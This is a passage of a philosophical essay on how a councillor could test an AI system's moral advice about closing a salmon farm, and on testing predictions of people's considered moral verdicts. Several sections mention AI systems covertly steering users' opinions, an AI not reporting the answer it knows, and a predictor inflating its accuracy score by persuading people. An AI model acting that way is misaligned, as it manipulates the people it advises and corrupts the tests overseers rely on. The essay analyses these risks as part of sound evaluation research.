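| Realism | Accuracy, if the answer key is right | The facts, and perhaps good method | Whether the verdict follows from the premises | Accuracy, if errors are independent |
| Cultural relativism | Knowledge of the group's standards | The facts, including what the group accepts | Whether the standards imply the verdict | Accuracy about one group's standards |
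| Street's constructivism | Little, unless the verdicts are the person's own | The facts, and skill at drawing out implications | Whether her values imply the verdict | Accuracy, if every system starts from her values |
| Ideal-observer and dispositional theories | Accuracy, where better information changed people's minds | Many of the facts an ideal judge would know | Whether an ideal judge could hold the views together | Accuracy, if the systems consider the same ideal judge |
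| Quasi-realist expressivism | Accuracy, by the standards of whoever marks the test | The facts, and perhaps good method | Whether someone can hold the attitudes together | A reason to share the attitude, if its sources are independent |
| Error theory | Knowledge of what people believe | The facts | The logic | Accuracy about the facts only |

Tests of past verdicts have trouble telling an expert from a mimic of common opinion. Cultural relativism removes this difficulty if a group's standards are just what most of its members think, because the mimic is then an expert. There would also be little point in training a model on old books to see whether it anticipates a moral change. A model that condemned interracial marriage would have been right by the standards of many places in 1930, even though those standards later changed. A more careful relativist could say that groups sometimes misapply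 their own standards. Many abolitionists argued that slaveholders were violating principles they already professed, and a model could have been right or wrong about whether they were.

For Street, the councillor's own considered judgments would make a better answer key than other people's opinions, which are weak evidence of what she has reason to do. On Firth's view, the most useful historical cases are those in which people changed their minds because they learned something or finally pictured what the victims went through, since that brought them closer to the ideal observer. A quasi-realist would grade the historical cases as a realist does and say that slavery was wrong whatever people thought of it, but would add that this judgment expresses her own attitude.

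Checkable questions are useful on every view, because even an error theorist wants to know what would happen to the ninety workers. On Street's view, the councillor may learn more from the answers than she would if realism were true. The worry about Shulman's proposal was that a system could reason perfectly from the wrong view of how much a fish's suffering matters. If the right starting point is the councillor's own values, she can supply it, and the system only needs to work out what follows. But she would have to describe her values accurately, and the system would have to use them instead of its own.

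Arguments also matter more on Street's view. If an argument proves that someone's judgments conflict, a realist can conclude that at least one of them is false, but not which. For Street, which one the person should give up depends on the rest of their values. Those values may be too vague or too evenly balanced to settle this, and then there is no answer for an expert to find. An error theorist can accept that the argument against the farm is valid, as long as she rejects one of its moral premises.

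Agreement between systems is the test whose value as evidence depends most on which view is true. If five systems that started with different values all came to recommend closing the farm, realism would help to explain this, and so would Korsgaard's constructivism, on which every agent has the same basic moral commitments. If the right answer instead depends on each person's values, the agreement would be more surprising. It would also be little evidence of what the councillor's values imply, because none of the systems started from hers. She would learn more by describing her values to all five and asking what follows from them.

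### Whether attitudes are easier to check than moral facts

If moral truths are facts about attitudes, novices might be in a better position than they seemed to be. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such truths would be easier for an AI system to find, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. One could extend the argument to the people who test the system:

1. Whether the councillor ought to close the farm depends on what she would favour if she knew more and had thought longer.
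2. What she would favour is a fact about her psychology.
3. People can check some facts of this kind by giving someone the information and the time, then asking her.
4. Therefore, people can check some moral answers without relying on their own moral judgment.

The conclusion is modest, and it is plausible if the first step is true. We can check what the councillor thinks after a month by asking her. This would give ethics the kind of test that McGrath and Nguyen could not find, at least for questions that people can settle with a month's thought.

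However, nobody can observe an idealised attitude. Researchers can give the councillor a month and some reports, but not every relevant fact, and her opinion might change again in the second month. If she changed her mind less and less as she learned more, that would be some evidence of where she would end up. But she might also have stopped because she was bored or had told her colleagues how she would vote.

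Someone also has to decide which conditions are ideal, another of Lewis's questions. Philosophers who define a person's good by what she would want under ideal conditions disagree about what those conditions are. Peter Railton asks what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed, while Richard Brandt includes only established knowledge. The difference could decide the councillor's vote. Science has not established how much a salmon feels, so she would know this on an account like Railton's but would have to judge without knowing it on one like Brandt's. It may also matter whether she spends her month reading statistics, watching the fish or visiting the workers' families. Whoever designs the month has to make value judgments about what counts as thinking well.

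Street could reply that the councillor's own standards of good thinking should settle this. If the councillor thinks that people judge badly when they have only seen figures, she ought to visit the farm. This is a reasonable answer, but her standards may not cover every choice that affects the result. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) raise a related difficulty with a much simpler case, arguing that neither Ann's own practical point of view nor that of agents in general entails that she has reason to buy a calculator. If they are right, Street has to specify the point of view differently before anyone can test what follows from it.

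People's idealised attitudes might also conflict. If the fishermen and the animal-welfare campaigners would still disagree about the farm under ideal conditions, the question of what we would value has no single answer. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories. A system could predict both groups' attitudes perfectly, and the council would still have to decide whose attitudes counted.

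Bentham's Bulldog also points out that the first step of the argument can't be verified. Observing people's attitudes cannot show that moral truth consists in them. A novice who certifies a moral expert this way therefore has to accept at least one philosophical claim she can't check.

### Human-like philosophy and correct philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives a reason to care about how people would reflect even if their way of reflecting is not uniquely correct. He works at Anthropic, but the views in the piece are his own. By "human-like philosophy" he means philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He leaves open whether such philosophy is also correct in some absolute sense, and thinks ethics is the clearest case where there may be no objectively correct method.

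Carlsmith starts from the fact that people have to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Suppose the council wrote a rule against cruel confinement with mink in mind. One AI system extends the rule to any animal that shows signs of stress, and another extends it only to animals that would roam alone in the wild. Both systems fit everything the council has decided so far, but they could give opposite answers about salmon. Carlsmith, whose own example is medical experiments on pigs, thinks there may be no uniquely correct extension in such cases. People may still care which extension an AI system chooses, because one of them is their own. Teaching it to a system might then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

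The distinction matters when testers choose between systems. If there is a correct way to do moral philosophy, very different reasoners might converge on it, and their agreement would help identify it. If the aim is human-like philosophy, a system could reason consistently, forecast well and agree with many other systems, yet extend the rule in a way the town would reject however long its residents thought about it. Testers would therefore need examples of people extending their concepts well. Carlsmith recommends collecting these more from real decisions than from academic papers. He also accepts that different people might reflect in different ways, so someone has to decide whose philosophy the system should do.

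Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy, and is more worried about whether they will do it. If moral truth depends on attitudes, it may therefore be easier for a system to know the right answer, but this may not make the system more likely to report that answer. Carlsmith also doubts that changes in moral opinion are a good check, since a new consensus may be wrong.

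Asking people directly can fail too, and his main example is manipulation. A very capable system might foresee that people would call one of its methods manipulative under one description and acceptable under another. It would then have to decide which description was fair, which is part of what it would be asking them. Similarly, if the councillor's considered view of the farm depended on whether the system began with the fish or with the workers, her answer would partly reflect the system's choice.

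### When the judge does not know which view is true

The councillor is unlikely to settle the dispute between realists and anti-realists in the time she has, but she can begin by testing the system's facts and its consistency, which matter on every view. A system that gets the number of fish wrong, or reverses its verdict when she rewords the question, has made a mistake even if error theory is true. If the system passes, she has ruled out some kinds of bad adviser, but she still has to find out whether it gives the fish the right moral weight.

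She could also ask the system which values its verdict depends on. If only the total harm matters, then with the earlier figures of 200,000 salmon and ninety years of lost work, closure is better when one salmon's suffering is more than about 1/2,200 as bad as a year of unemployment, and anyone can check that division. She could then tell the system that she cares more about loyalty to the workers, or less about fish, and see whether its advice changes as it should. On Street's view, this tests much of what an expert would need to be able to do. On a realist view, a moral expert should also be able to tell her if the weight she gives to a salmon is wrong, and the test leaves out this important ability.

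Agreement among systems should count in proportion to her confidence that they are all answering the same question. Suppose she thinks it is as likely that there is one answer for everyone as that the answer depends on her own values, which the systems do not know. Five partly independent systems recommend closure. In the earlier calculation, this raised the probability that closure was right from 50 to 85 per cent. If the answer depends on her values, the probability stays at 50 per cent. If such agreement was equally likely in both cases, her overall probability that closure is right should be about 67 per cent. If it was three times as likely when there is one answer for everyone, the agreement also raises the probability that there is one to 75 per cent, and her overall probability to about 76 per cent.

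She doesn't need to give error theory much weight in this decision. If it is true, no vote is morally better than another, so she can't make a moral mistake by testing the system as though the theory were false. She could still waste time she would rather spend on something else.

For the remaining views, she could ask each system both what the council ought to do and what her own values imply she should do. If a system gives the same answer to both questions, she can vote without first deciding whether Street or the realists are right, although both answers could still be wrong. If it recommends closure in one answer and renewal in the other, she should ask it which of her values are mistaken, and why.

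## Predicting what people would endorse on reflection

If a system tells the councillor what her own values imply about the salmon farm, she can check the answer by thinking the question through herself. This would test a prediction about her reflectively endorsed judgment, which is the judgment she would hold given specified information, arguments and time to think, and would stand by afterwards. She can't do this before Thursday, but researchers could test the system on other people and other questions. A good record would give her some reason to believe its prediction about her.

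### A sealed prediction

A test of this kind could work as follows:

1. A person records her first verdict on a moral question.
2. Researchers decide what she will read, how long she will have, and which opposing arguments she will hear. They do not let the system choose any of this.
3. The system receives her first verdict, the researchers' plan and whatever she has agreed to reveal about her values. It predicts her final verdict, and the researchers seal the prediction so that neither she nor anyone she talks to can see it.
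4. She reflects without help from any AI system and records her final verdict.
5. The researchers open the prediction and score it.
6. Some months later, they ask whether she still stands by her verdict and by the way she reached it.

A randomly chosen control group answers the same question twice, with no reading or discussion in between, to show how many answers change just because the question is repeated. Asking people again later matters because a change of mind can fade, as most of the AI's persuasive effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

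People can run this test without knowing whether the farm should close. Council members who disagree about the fish could still agree on whether the system had correctly predicted a colleague's final verdict, so the test could give them something like the public licence that Nguyen thought ethics lacked. But the licence would cover only predictions of people's considered views, and those views may be wrong.

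### Scoring the changed cases

Most people will probably keep their initial verdicts, so a system can score well by predicting no change, without any information about how people reflect. Suppose 100 people consider whether to close a farm like this one, and 30 of them change their verdicts. The table compares four ways of predicting who will change.

| Prediction | Changes caught, out of 30 | False alarms, out of 70 | Correct predictions, out of 100 |
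|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 30 people chosen at random change | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| A weak system's choice of 30 people | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| A better system's choice of 30 people | 20 | 10 | 80 |

The better system's total score is only ten points higher than the score from predicting that nobody changes their mind, although it identifies two-thirds of the changes. The weak system's total is the same as that prediction's, but it identifies 15 changes, compared with about nine expected by chance. Because the total reflects little of this skill, researchers should report results for the changed cases separately.

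The better system predicts a change of mind for 20 of the 30 people who do change and 10 of the 70 who don't, so a prediction of change has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. If the system predicts that the councillor will change her mind, the probability that she will rises from 30 to 67 per cent.

A system could also do well using only information about which way most people move. Suppose that 50 of the 100 favour closure at first, and that 25 people then switch to closure and five switch away from it. Seventy people end up favouring closure, so a system that predicted closure for everyone would also score 70, without using any information about the particular person it was advising.

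Some changes may be impossible to predict. If 15 of the 30 people would have changed their answers at random just from being asked again, even a perfect predictor of the effects of reflection could not reliably score above about 85.

### How much reflection changes people's minds

Deliberative polls provide the best large-scale evidence about what people would endorse on reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey the participants, give them balanced information and a chance to discuss it, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial changes in average opinion are not uncommon.

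Deliberation sometimes hardly changes the average opinion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. This could mean that two people in a hundred changed sides, or that thirty moved one way and twenty-eight the other. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

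*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) tracked individuals' answers in two online polls about the metaverse and generative AI, the larger of which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. A control group of similar size answered the same questions twice without deliberating. The researchers compared pairs of people to see whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly at first still did so at the end. On a typical question in the larger poll, this order changed for about 38 per cent of pairs after deliberation, compared with about 35 per cent of pairs in the control group.

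Most of this reshuffling therefore happened without any deliberation. Some people in the control group may have thought about the questions on their own, but many probably never had a firm opinion about rules for the metaverse. The councillor has studied the farm for weeks, so her answer may be more stable. Still, without a control group, testers could easily mistake unstable answers for the effects of reflection.

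### Predicting one person's answers

To predict how someone's view will change, a system first has to know how she differs from other people. Doctors also need predictions about individuals when a patient is unconscious and cannot say whether she would want a ventilator. They usually ask a relative. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' choices about 68 per cent of the time.

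Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's choice from facts such as her age and sex and from the choices of similar patients. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and earlier decisions. Researchers can test such predictors on healthy people by asking what they would want if they fell ill. But a quick answer is a first judgment, and the same person might choose differently after a month of thinking about what life on a ventilator would be like.

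Early attempts to simulate individuals more broadly had encouraging results. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to survey questions. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. A second team built "digital twins" of about 2,000 people from more than 500 survey answers each, and reported a similar figure of 88 per cent.

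In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then tested those twins in 19 new studies. Accuracy depended on how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The twins, which were given more than 500 of each person's answers about their personality, abilities and preferences, averaged 0.748. That was hardly better than a model given only basic facts such as age, education and politics, which scored 0.746. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

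The twins did better at ranking people on a given question. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the model given only the basic facts. Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across each person's answers to different questions. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with or rejects.

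In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found that this problem is common. They compared language models' predictions in four datasets with a rule that always predicts the average answer to the question, and the rule was more accurate in all four. The rule is a version of the mimic from earlier tests, since it uses only what people in general think.

The language model's predictions missed stable differences between individuals as well as random variation. In a dataset where people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of the variation around the average answer was stable. The model's predictions accounted for only about 5 per cent of all the variation. Training two models on people's answers made the models worse at predicting a particular person's answer to a particular question.

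The language model did better on ten questions about which policies people supported. On these, it picked up about a quarter of the stable differences in how individuals answered particular questions, compared with less than 1 per cent on most of the others. This is mildly encouraging, because the councillor's question is closer to a policy question than to a personality test. A simple statistical method that could learn from other people's answers to the same question did considerably better than the language model. A system might therefore predict the councillor's considered verdict better if it had seen what other people concluded after thinking about the same farm.

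### Predicting changes of mind

An early attempt to predict considered judgments used questions of fact. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, while others asked whether a politician's statement was true. People gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds, then could revise it twice with more time, up to a total of about four minutes for the estimates and eight for the political statements.

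The researchers scored each prediction by its squared distance from the person's final answer, so lower scores were better. On the estimates, always predicting 50 per cent scored 0.138, and the best method scored 0.098. On the political statements, the figures were 0.137 and 0.123. The best method used other people's answers to the same question and no information about the person answering.

For comparison, the researchers tried a method that had the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence. It scored 0.216 on the estimates, much worse than always predicting 50 per cent. A moral expert could similarly mispredict what people think if it assumed that they would reach the right verdict.

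Evans and colleagues considered their dataset poorly suited to the purpose. People's quick and slow answers were too similar, and most people answered too few questions to reveal how they differed. The researchers recommended collecting more data about each person and using tasks that need more thought. They also suggested questions that are not about objective facts.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied changes of opinion directly. The researchers had 1,035 people talk with GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, they had secretly told GPT-4o to steer the person towards a particular view. Four language models then read each conversation and the person's initial rating of a related statement, and predicted the final rating on a 100-point scale.

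The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, but most of the models did about as well as someone who predicted no change for everyone. That person would have been wrong by about 16 points on average, because that is how much people's ratings changed. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points, and the other three models by between 15.6 and 16.6. Adding information about the person's background and personality made little difference. The task was also easier than a sealed prediction, because the models had seen the whole conversation. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

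Evidence from newer models is no more encouraging. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how models and people react to real arguments, and finds only slight agreement about which arguments change minds. Jang and colleagues used six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, to imitate participants in the Korean poll on the reactors. They gave each simulated participant a real person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, then had it read summaries of both sides and debate in a group of six.

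Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the models, compared with 57 per cent among the real participants. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real participants still favoured resuming it. The debate itself seems to have made little difference. When the simulated participants wrote their arguments without seeing anyone else's, the final results were within nine percentage points of those from the debates.

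However, the simulated debates were much thinner than the real three-day session, and five facts are very little to know about a person. Imitating people is also different from predicting what they will do, and someone might predict a friend's vote better than she could imitate him. Researchers could not fairly ask these models to predict the Korean result, because all six already knew it. They would need a poll held after the models were trained, or one with unpublished results.

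None of this work tested whether a system could predict what moral verdict a person would reach after reflecting at length without AI help. The existing evidence gives the councillor little reason to trust such predictions yet. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because the organisers of a deliberative poll already collect opinions before and after the event and would only need to add the sealed predictions and a later survey.

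### Order and influence

Reflection may not lead a person to a single answer. The order in which philosophers read well-known cases affects their judgments, so the councillor might favour closure if she visited the fish first and renewal if she began with the workers' families. The people she reflects with could also affect her answer. Goyal and colleagues analysed a third poll, in which American students discussed political and climate reforms in 116 small groups. Members moved further towards supporting a proposal when more of their group's discussion of it was supportive, even if they had said nothing about it themselves. Some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly, so the discussion may not have caused the whole difference.

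One person can't reflect on the same question afresh twice, but researchers can randomly assign people to weigh the considerations in different orders. Suppose 70 per cent favour closure when they consider the fish first, and 40 per cent when they consider the workers first. If the two groups are large enough to be comparable, at least 30 per cent of people would reach a different verdict in a different order. A good system should give those people a probability for each verdict and warn them that the order matters. If moral truth depends on what a person would endorse, the question may have no settled answer for some of them.

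This dependence on circumstances also lets a system raise its score by influencing people. Suppose 50 of 100 people would favour closure after reflecting alone. A system that predicted closure for everyone would be correct for 50 of them. If its advice also persuaded 20 of the others to favour closure, it would be correct for 70. The system would appear to understand people better, even though the gain came from changing their views.

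The seal and the ban on AI help prevent this during the test, but they can't prevent it once people use the system. If the councillor learns that she would probably favour closure after a month of reflection, she may stop thinking and vote for closure. Researchers could measure this effect by showing the prediction to half the people before they start reflecting. If 80 per cent of predictions come true in that group and 65 per cent in the other, the system's predictive accuracy is 65 per cent, and the extra 15 points come from its influence on people.

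### Reflection that nobody can carry out

Researchers can't test a prediction of what the councillor would conclude with complete knowledge and unlimited time, but they could measure how the accuracy of predictions changes as reflection gets longer. A system that had learned only from hour-long reflections might predict the results of a day's thought well, a month's thought less well and a year's thought hardly at all. If its accuracy stayed about the same over all these periods, researchers would have some reason to trust it for periods slightly longer than the longest they had tested, though its predictions about complete knowledge would still be extrapolations.

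In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that the fully informed self in theories like Railton's could serve as a judge. Sobel argued that such a person would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that some of this knowledge conflicts. For example, a salmon worker may never have thought of leaving his town, and someone who remembered ten years in a city could not experience his life as he does. If she forgot the city in order to experience his life, she could no longer compare the two lives.

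Rosati added that absorbing that much information might give someone a very different personality. The councillor could reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should decide how she votes. Different routes to full information might also produce different people, with no obvious way to choose between them.

These objections are much weaker against a month of reading and discussion. The councillor would still be recognisably herself, and she would say in the follow-up whether she accepts how she reached her verdict. Her verdict would therefore have some authority for her that a stranger's would lack. But this argument supports only the kind of reflection she has actually been through. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of her verdict after a month would not show that she has a fully informed self with a single opinion about the farm.

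Reflection may also make someone's views worse. A slaveholder in 1850 could have spent a month reading both sides, become more convinced that slavery was right, and stood by that conclusion for the rest of his life. A system that predicted this would rightly score as accurate, but the slaveholder would still have had no good reason to treat the prediction as moral advice. Someone who accepts Street's verdict on Caligula might say that slavery was right by the slaveholder's own values, but most people would take the example as a reason to reject that standard.

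Thoughtful people can also keep disagreeing after reflection. Suppose a council of nine favours closure by five to four, and a reliable system predicts the same split after a month of reflection. The members would learn that more thought would probably not settle their dispute, but they would still not know which side was right. If the system instead predicted that eight of the nine would come to oppose closure, the council would have a good reason to postpone the vote.

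### What a good predictor would be good for

A strong record on this test would justify trusting the system's predictions of what people like the councillor would conclude after a particular kind of reflection. If moral truth depends on a person's considered attitudes, that is close to trusting the system about morality itself, as long as the reflection meets the right standard. A moral realist would also have to assume that reflection tends to bring people closer to the truth.

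The premise that reflection improves judgment is plausible. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, slower judgments were more accurate on average than quick ones, though by less than the researchers had hoped. But the experiment used questions with factual answers, and nobody has an answer key for testing whether the same holds for disputed moral questions.

Suppose the realist is right, and that the councillor's first verdicts on hard questions are correct 60 per cent of the time and her considered verdicts 75 per cent. A system correctly predicts 90 per cent of her considered verdicts, and is equally likely to mispredict correct and incorrect ones. Its predictions will then match the moral truth 70 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). If she has to vote on Thursday, she would do better to follow them than her first reaction. But even a perfect predictor would match the moral truth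 only 75 per cent of the time, because it would reproduce every mistake she would make after a month's thought.

A moral expert would have to recognise some of those mistakes. But if it gave its own verdict when asked to predict someone else's, it would lose marks on the test even when it was right and the other person was wrong. The councillor should therefore ask it two separate questions: what she would conclude after a month, and whether that conclusion would be correct. Its test results give her reason to trust only its answer to the first.

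A system might be able to predict how people's moral views respond to any argument without being as good at moral reasoning as they are. It would need to know a great deal about how people reason. But like an experienced campaigner, it might have learned which arguments move which people without having learned which arguments are good. Even if it could tell which were good, it might not use that ability when giving advice.

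The councillor could keep checking the system's predictions after she started to rely on them. She could choose one decision in ten at random and think it through for a month before looking at the prediction. This would show her whether the predictions still matched the conclusions she reached on reflection, and it would keep her in some practice at making decisions herself.
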